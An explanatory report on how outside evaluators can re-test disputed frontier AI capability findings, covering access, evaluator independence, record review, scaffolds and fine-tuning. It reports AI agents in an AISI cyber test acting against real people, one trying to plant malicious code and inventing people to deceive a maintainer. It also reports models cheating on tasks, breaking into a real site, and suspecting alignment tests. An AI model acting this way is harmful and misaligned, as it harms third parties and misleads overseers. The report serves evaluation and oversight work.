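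Getting more than ordinary customer access to a closed model requires the developer's permission and perhaps its government's. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government earlier in 2026 blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic's Glasswing program and OpenAI's Daybreak program give chosen partners access to advanced models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists now need government approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary. A foreign institute may therefore need permission from both the developer and the US government.

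EU members can press the Commission for an evaluation. Other states could copy the EU's law and make access a condition of selling a model in their country, but a developer might find it easier to leave a small market than to hand over its model. Several states acting together would be harder to ignore. A state can also ask an institute that already has access to run particular tests, though it would have to trust the institute's account of the results.

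Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, including France and Japan. An international network of institutes began joint testing in November 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. In a 2025 exercise, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The main purpose was to improve methods, for instance by finding out why institutes get different results from the same test in different languages. That experience would help in a disputed case, but joint testing has not given members a right to examine closed models.

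Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, so a small institute can run another's published test without building everything from scratch. Using the same software also makes it less likely that a difference in their scores comes from the setup.

### Ties between evaluators and developers

A re-test is more persuasive if the evaluator could have published the opposite result without suffering for it. Payment from the developer is the most obvious threat to this independence, but an evaluator can also depend on a developer for access, computing power or future jobs. Taxpayers fund AISI, for example, but it relies on developers' goodwill for early access and has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to judge.

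When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts they have had with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. These ties count against an expert but are not automatically disqualifying. A strict ban would exclude many people who know how to test frontier models, because they usually learned by working with the companies. The developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission makes the choice.

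In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed instead that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. He named METR as an example of an evaluator and cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes embed in banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because of personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably not meet the same standard.

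Gyges also argues that METR is not financially independent. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, and this access could be worth millions of dollars. It also has indirect links to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient's main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient had financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

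Two further objections concern METR's size and authority. It has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR also lacks the legal authority that bank supervisors have, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

These objections are not equally serious for a re-test. METR's small size is a serious problem if its job is to supervise a whole company, but a few skilled people can re-test one disputed finding. Free use of the models is hard to avoid, because METR would need much more money from elsewhere to pay for the computing itself. Personal ties matter more for a judgment about whether a model can replace an expert than for a score that other evaluators can reproduce. Readers cannot easily check such a judgment, and sympathy for the people who made the original finding could influence it.

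METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report under terms that varied between reviews. For one on misaligned behavior, published on October 20, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its publication review, though they made minor changes in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto can make evaluators more cautious even if the company never uses it.

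Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out new terms for METR's team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up its veto.

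Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian).

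Anthropic again had the right to redact METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, and METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything removed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. So METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic does not share, but it is harder to know whether it would do so if the result might stop a major release.

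The new terms largely address the concern about censorship, but they give METR no authority over Anthropic and do not remove the personal ties. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A company can still replace an evaluator it dislikes without breaking that pledge.

Working with several developers reduces an evaluator's dependence on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. If one of them withdrew, METR could continue with the others and tell the public what had happened. The departing company would then have to explain itself, which gives METR some protection, though much less than a legal right to stay would.

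Apollo Research, another evaluator, supports embedding evaluators in AI companies. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version just before public release come too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument also applies to disputed findings, since evaluators inside the company could question a weak test while there is still time to repeat it before release.

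Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. A below-threshold finding is easy to test this way, provided the developer has stated what result would have changed its conclusion.

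Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would answer part of Gyges's objection, since a critic who distrusts METR could ask someone else to run the same test. The second team would still need access to the model, which would normally have to come from Anthropic if the model is closed and unreleased.

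## Choosing what to re-examine and securing access to the model

An evaluator can re-examine a disputed finding by reviewing the developer's record, repeating the developer's test, or running a new test with independent methods. Each option goes deeper than the one before and usually takes more work and more cooperation from the developer, so it makes sense to start with the shallowest one that could settle the dispute.

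### Three depths of re-evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) classes reviewing and repeating as "confirmation", because both check the developer's work. It calls a test with independent methods a "robustness" assessment.

A reviewer of the record checks whether the tests measure what they are meant to and whether the conclusion follows from the results. For example, a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data, might test real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. The reviewer also looks for bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But documents describe how the developer meant a test to work, so they may not show that a tool was broken during the runs.

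Repeating the test with the same prompts and scoring, on the same model or a nearly identical one, can expose such faults. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a cut-off, such as a model reported to be narrowly below a threshold for autonomous AI research. A repeat may also show that small changes in the prompt change the score. However, it copies the original design, so if the original scaffold was weak, a second low score will add little evidence.

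A new test is the right choice when critics think the developer used weak elicitation or poor tasks. If different methods lead to the same conclusion, the finding becomes more credible. If they don't, the evaluator has to work out why, which is difficult after changing the tasks, scaffold and scoring all at once. It therefore helps to repeat a few of the original runs first, then change one thing at a time.

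*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep the scoring the same in any comparison, but to adapt the prompts if they want to know the best a model can do. It also advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

| What critics dispute | Where to start | What to do if that is not enough |
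|---|---|---|
| The task | Review the test's design | Run a new test with a better task |
| The elicitation | Repeat a few of the original runs | Run a new test with a stronger setup |
| The scoring | Rescore the saved attempts | Repeat the test if the records are incomplete |
| The cut-off | Review the developer's reasoning | Ask the developer to state a cut-off, since more runs won't supply one |
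| The version | Check which version the developer tested | Repeat the test on the released version |

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model close to one might need both kinds of assessment. That is reasonable in ordinary testing, but in a dispute people often disagree about how far the model is from the threshold, so the developer's estimate of that distance shouldn't decide how deep the re-evaluation goes.

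### What a reviewable record contains

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Their checklist has 28 items in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to, with a sample question and the results that would establish or rule out the dangerous ability;
- the number and type of questions, and how people or a model graded the answers;
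- the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time and the elicitation methods;
- the average or best score, the number of runs and the uncertainty;
- human scores for comparison, or an explanation of why there are none;
- the overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

Some of these details could help an attacker. The developer can leave those out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every item and still have run a poor test.

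*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some items are alternatives, which left 23 to compare. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. The reporting on individual tests met fewer items than this combined total. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable items, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4.

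The seven missing items included sample questions, full details of the elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. In a dispute, re-evaluators need the elicitation details to repeat the test properly and the falsification conditions to know what result would overturn the finding.

Reed and colleagues also showed that a reviewer can learn a lot without running a model. They compared the Gemini results with published scores from human experts. The model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one test, which favors the model, but the comparison still gives readers a better idea of the model's ability than DeepMind's report did.

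Another example needed new runs. OpenAI had reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked a single right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where they had to identify every correct option. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement because both models had reached its practical limit.

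All three authors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score the reports differently. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

STREAM was written for question sets, so reviewers need further records when a dispute concerns an AI agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the scaffold, tools, reasoning setting, and limits on tokens, attempts and time. Evaluators should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals and broken tasks. Reviewers need the transcripts as well as the scores to verify these checks. When METR read GPT-5.4's successful attempts and excluded those that involved cheating, its estimate of the length of task the model could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

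### Levels of access

A re-test also requires access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
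|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs and raw reasoning. They can use several checkpoints and a safeguards-off version, and can turn filters off. | Minimal: for example, the system prompt, the tools available to the model and brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators can also fine-tune the model, change how it selects words and see the probability of each word. | Substantial: adds detailed testing methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
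| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal states and choose their own training objective. | Comprehensive: adds full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the least a developer must provide to outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice, though the Code only requires "appropriate" access. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

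A developer can provide different levels of model access and information, and in a dispute it often should. At the minimal level of information, it might attest only that outsiders' results don't contradict its own, as OpenAI once did for METR. That is of little use when the developer's results are in dispute. A re-evaluator may therefore need the full internal transcripts even if black-box access to the model is enough.

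Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards for a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and logging what they do. For especially sensitive tasks, evaluators could work at the developer's offices.

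### What each restriction hides

Without access to a version of the model with its safeguards off, evaluators can't easily tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Removing a model's trained refusals may not be enough, because separate filters can still block its answers. Evaluators who have only the public product also face usage limits, which may prevent them from running enough attempts for a reliable result.

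Without the raw reasoning, evaluators can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model couldn't solve the task, misread it or chose to fail. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that a high score might block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still answered correctly. But Apollo needed the reasoning to find that in 52% of the samples the model showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test.

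Evaluators who can't fine-tune a model may miss abilities that prompts don't bring out but a little extra training would. This matters most if customers can fine-tune the model, or if the threshold covers attackers who steal the weights.

Evaluators on a short deadline miss whatever takes longer to find. In one to three weeks, they can try standard prompts and existing tests, but they usually can't build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Charnock and colleagues note that deeper access can partly make up for limited time. For example, seeing word probabilities can reduce the number of samples evaluators need for a precise estimate. But evaluators also need time to use deeper access, so a developer can't simply substitute access for time or time for access.

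### Why the version matters

Giving evaluators more time before release creates another difficulty, because the model may change while they work on it. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4, which lets them start sooner.

AISI's two tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much difference a newer checkpoint can make. The institute used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to attack. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Decoder describes the other, "Cooling Tower", as a simulation of an industrial control system.

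AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first results in April 2026. The model completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower". AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range.

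Both results depended on the test conditions. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress at that limit. But the ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the checkpoint had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of its capability.

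The version of the model AISI tested in April was different from the one behind the May results, so those results don't show that AISI made a mistake. Someone who saw only the name "Mythos Preview" on both reports might wrongly conclude that elicitation in the first test was weak.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. If the two checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones", luck would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the newer one about 18% of the time. The successes on "Cooling Tower" make luck a less likely explanation for the whole improvement. An evaluator who needs to separate the effects of version and method should run both versions with both methods.

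### A sample access request

Suppose a developer reports that its new model is below its cyber threshold. The main evidence is that the model failed all ten attempts to complete an attack on a simulated company network. The developer tested a safeguards-off checkpoint from six weeks before release and used a simple scaffold. Critics object to both the version and the elicitation, and a government institute offers to re-test the model. The institute needs the developer's agreement unless it has the legal power to demand access. It could make the following request.

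| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Versions | Safeguards-off versions of the original checkpoint and the released model, plus the ordinary released model. The developer keeps all three available until the dispute is over. |
| Permissions | Filters off, raw reasoning visible, the institute's own scaffold and tools, fine-tuning, and enough capacity for ten attempts at once |
| Records | The original prompts, scaffold, settings and token limits, and full transcripts of the ten attempts |
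| Days | 20 business days, counted from when the institute has working access |
| Runs | 60 scored attempts of up to 100 million tokens each |
| Security | A closed network, live monitoring, a written scope for the agent and notice of any incident within 24 hours |
| Publication | The institute publishes its own conclusion. The developer has five business days to correct facts and request narrow redactions. |

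The institute would use the ordinary released model on harmless programming tasks, to check that removing the refusals hasn't weakened the safeguards-off version. It would divide the 60 scored attempts as follows:

| Version | Developer's method | Institute's method |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 10 attempts | 10 attempts |
| Released model | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |

The released model gets the most attempts with the new method because that combination matters most to the dispute. If the true success rate for this combination is 10%, the institute has a 96% chance of seeing at least one success in 30 attempts. If all 30 fail, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 10% with that setup. The groups of ten can reveal only large differences. If one version never succeeds, the other needs four successes before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, since luck alone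 would give it that lead about 4% of the time.

Before the scored runs, the institute and the developer should agree on what each result would mean. The original finding rested on the model never completing the attack, so one genuine success by the released model would remove that support. The developer could still defend its conclusion with other evidence, such as the presence of defenders on real networks.

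The 20 days might include three for installing the model and checking the tasks, three for repeating the original test, seven for building a better scaffold, four for the remaining scored runs, and three for reading transcripts and writing up the results. The institute should develop its scaffold on tasks other than the scored ones. If it fine-tunes the model, it should report those attempts separately.

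The security terms respond to recent accidents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. The models had internet access and ran without the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

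AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but it hadn't told them which uses were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In the sample request, the institute would put copies of common hacking tools on the closed network and require a written reason for any outside connection. This restriction may still lower the score below what a real attacker could achieve, so the institute should disclose it.

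The agent's instructions should list the systems it may attack and forbid contact with anyone outside the test. Before the first run, staff should confirm that the intended solution works and that no invented company shares its name with a real website. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models broke into a real site during a test by the security company Irregular, because the fictional target had the same name as the site and the test network was accidentally connected to the internet.

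Live monitoring should be able to stop a run automatically. The 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the six days between July 28, when AISI discovered the problem, and August 3, when it told OpenAI.

Before publication, the developer could ask the institute to remove attack details or trade secrets, but not an unwelcome result. The institute would say what kind of material it had removed and whether its conclusion depended on that material. As with STREAM, another independent body could examine the full version and confirm both statements. The developer would also promise not to train on the institute's tasks, because doing so would contaminate later tests.

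A developer may agree to only part of this. The institute could give up fine-tuning if the threshold concerns attackers who can't do it themselves. It should be much more reluctant to give up the released model or the safeguards-off version, because a low score would then do little to support the developer's finding.

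## Building a stronger agent for the re-test

An evaluator with access to the right version of the model still has to get better results from it than the developer did, or show that a serious attempt to do so failed. Most of this work goes into the agent, which is the model plus its prompts, tools and scaffold. Starting with easy fixes makes sense, because a broken tool or faulty scoring script would spoil the results of every more ambitious method.

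### Setting up the experiment

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute wrote to make elicitation consistent across its teams. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. In a re-test, the obvious baseline is the developer's original setup. Researchers also keep the final test tasks out of the development work, and report the methods that failed as well as those that helped. Reporting failures helps colleagues at the institute avoid repeating them. In a dispute, a record of ten sensible methods that did not raise the score is also evidence for the developer's finding.

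A small task set can be difficult to split between tuning the agent and scoring it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests trying things out by hand on two to five tasks, tuning the agent on 70–80% of the set, and saving 20–30% for the final score. That works for a large question set, but a set of 40 hacking challenges would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. A re-evaluator also needs the full original set to compare results with the developer's. It is therefore better to tune the agent on similar tasks from elsewhere.

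### The steps in order

| Step | Main cost | Failures it can cure |
|---|---|---|
| Read the first test's transcripts | Staff time | Correct answers marked wrong, refusals, misread instructions |
| Repair tools and formats | A little programming and a rerun | Missing software, commands the scaffold cannot read, runs that end too early |
| Improve the prompt | Many short runs | A model that does not know what counts as success or answers without thinking |
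| Improve the scaffold | Days or weeks of programming | Forgotten results, poor planning, giving up too soon |
| Sample several answers and select one | Computing costs that grow with each attempt | Success that comes only some of the time |
| Fine-tune the model | Specialist staff, training data, computing and deeper access | Trained refusals, unfamiliar tools, skills that prompts do not bring out |

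The first step is to read the transcripts, because a score does not show why the model failed. When METR (2026) compared several scaffolds, a researcher looked for tasks on which one scaffold did much worse than another and read the transcripts of those runs. In some of them the model had answered correctly, but the scoring code rejected the answer because it contained extra spaces or line breaks. Rescoring those runs corrected the error.

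Some faults come from how a model is hosted rather than from the test. The International Network warns that a hosting company may run a compressed version of a model or limit how much text the model can read at once. To catch such problems, an evaluator should run a few tasks before changing the prompt and check that the scores roughly match published ones.

If the model still fails with working tools and clear instructions, the scaffold may be the cause. ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. METR's Triframe is more complicated. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

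Sampling more answers helps only if someone can recognize a good one. A hacker can check whether a program crashed, but a laboratory plan often can't be checked quickly. One substitute is a vote among several copies of the model, although OpenAI found that this did not improve its open-weight model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

### What outsiders gained in 2024

Three experiments from 2024 give an idea of how much these steps can add. In the first, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, challenged the low scores on Meta's CyberSecEval 2. Meta had shown each model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to answer in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning. Project Zero's agent, Naptime, could browse the code, run Python scripts, use a debugger and check its own answers. It had up to 16 steps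 per attempt.

Naptime produced the rise from 5% to 100% that critics of developers' tests often cite. In Meta's paper, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 on buffer overflows, flaws in which too much input overwrites neighboring memory. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 with one attempt per task and 1.00 with ten. Glazunov and Brand also allowed 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, which raised the score only to 0.20, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason rather than from extra attempts.

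Project Zero reported a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on Meta's other set, which covered more advanced memory flaws, but the gain from Naptime itself was smaller. GPT-4 Turbo, which achieved the 0.76, had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 presumably belonged to another model. Adding a more reliable crash detector alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with the original prompt to 0.32. Many of the programs also had an easy, unintended way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the original prompt scored 0.32 in 20 attempts and Naptime scored 0.55. Naptime was still clearly better, but a re-evaluator who reported only the first comparison would have overstated its effect.

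Adding one sentence to the prompt could also make a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on buffer overflows with Naptime and 20 attempts. It scored up to 0.72 when the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability, an instruction the earlier prompt had left out.

In the second experiment, described in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2024) tested an agent on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. Their agent solved 81 of 85, or 95%. It had more turns, common hacking tools, a stricter output format and up to five attempts per puzzle. It also reasoned before each action and made a plan partway through.

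Comparing the result with DeepMind's exaggerates what the agent added, because Palisade used newer models. The agent ran mostly on GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plans. Palisade's own runs allow a fairer comparison. With a basic agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt each and 43 in ten attempts. When GPT-4o also wrote the plans, the improved agent solved 79 in five attempts. No single change explains the gain, since removing any one feature from the final agent reduced the number of puzzles solved by three to eight.

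Palisade's lead over an earlier agent, EnIGMA, is also smaller than it looks. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full set of 100 puzzles. Palisade excluded 15 of them, mostly because they needed web resources that were unavailable. If the remaining 85 include all 72 that EnIGMA solved, its score on those 85 would be about 85%.

Some answers may have been in the models' training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of these may have been easy. The final agent solved at least 72 of the other 76 puzzles. The researchers could not rule out that the training data contained more of the answers, but they believe the improvement was genuine.

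In the third experiment, METR (2024) started with a working agent and gained much less. It tested agents on 195 tasks that it had never used to develop them. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained another model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

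METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and few of its tasks tested dangerous skills, so further improvement may have been possible. But two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so replacing a scaffold can also lower a score.

The starting points probably explain much of the difference between these results. Meta's test gave the model no tools and no room to reason, and Palisade's basic agent often found an answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. METR's basic agent had no comparable handicap. A re-evaluator can therefore get some idea of the likely gain from how the developer ran its test. If the developer already used a sound agent, a gain like Naptime's is unlikely.

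### Whether scaffolds still matter

The advantage of elaborate scaffolds seems to have shrunk as models have improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best available agents with minimal ones on SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy.

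*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores on software tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range narrowed only partly because high scores leave less room for improvement, since moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed 30% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer models'. But the newer range covers fewer scaffolds, which would also make it narrower.

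*Beyond the Model* (2026) found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenCode, a full coding product, beat a minimal scaffold by about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max but by only 2.67 points with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. The paper also suggests that very weak models cannot use a complex scaffold reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on buffer overflows fit this. It scored 0.21 with Naptime in 20 attempts, against 0.19 with Meta's original prompt.

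Even the products that AI companies sell to programmers may add little to a model's performance. METR tested Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and neither model handled significantly longer tasks than it did in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. The products may have been at a disadvantage because their designers expected a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

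A poorly matched scaffold can still greatly lower a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on software tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace of five models on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, in which the same model's score differed by up to 28 points.

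The best scaffold also varies from model to model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the leaderboard's data and found that switching scaffolds on GAIA helped some models and hurt others. To measure a model's maximum capability, they recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best. They caution that scaffolds built for one benchmark may not work as well elsewhere.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If the evaluator sets a tight token limit, a scaffold that uses more tokens than necessary could make a model look weaker.

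It seems worth trying two or three quite different scaffolds, including the developer's own, before spending months building an elaborate new one. Most of this evidence comes from programming and from models older than those now in dispute, so scaffolds may matter more in biology or cybersecurity.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Fine-tuning is the strongest of these methods because it changes the model itself. It can also reveal abilities a model is deliberately hiding, although that requires separate checks.

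*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used fine-tuning before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so refusals in the released version are weak evidence of what an attacker could do. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

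OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. It then trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges with a command line. For hacking, the researchers used three separate sets of challenges. They trained the model on 264 easier ones, used a second set to decide when to stop training, and took the final score from a professional-level set. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

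The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it scored one point higher. In outside tests with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. The hacking version improved slightly on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. Without hints, it solved none of the simulated network attacks.

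Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the remaining hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time and abandoning promising approaches. More hacking practice did not fix these weaknesses. They also tried training the model on successful solutions from another model and letting it choose among several possible next actions. None of these additional methods added more than four percentage points.

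According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. That finding is much better supported than one based on the released version alone. The evidence is clearer in cybersecurity, where the model failed the harder tests outright. In biology, much of the reassurance comes from the comparison with o3, and critics had already disputed OpenAI's finding that o3 was below the threshold. If that finding was wrong, scoring slightly below o3 does not show that gpt-oss was safe.

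OpenAI also acknowledges that it may not have brought out everything the model can do. Its scaffolds were simple and its training data were limited, lacking, for instance, any previously unknown flaws in real software. An outside team with better data could reasonably try again.

This kind of testing is uncommon. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence that it had done so. The gpt-oss study provides such evidence for one release.

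Fine-tuning can also add an ability that the model did not have before. If a small amount of training produces a large improvement, the model probably had most of the skill already. An improvement that takes months of training on specialist data is better evidence of what an attacker with the same data could build than of what the original model could do. Evaluators should therefore report how much training they used and keep the fine-tuned score separate from the original model's.

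### How tuning on the test inflates a score

Suppose a test has 40 tasks and the model has a 30% chance of solving each one, whatever agent it runs in. An evaluator tries 20 versions of the agent on all 40 tasks and keeps the one that scores highest. Their scores differ only by luck, but the best version will solve 17 or 18 tasks on average, about 44%. If the cut-off is 40%, at least one version has a 91% chance of reaching it. On 40 new tasks, the winning agent would score 30% on average.

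Luck matters less if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others. But evaluators can also inflate a score by fixing individual failures. Palisade, for example, developed its agent over several weeks on the same puzzles it used for the final score, and installed software the model had tried to use. A real attacker would install useful software too, but without a separate set of puzzles, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new targets.

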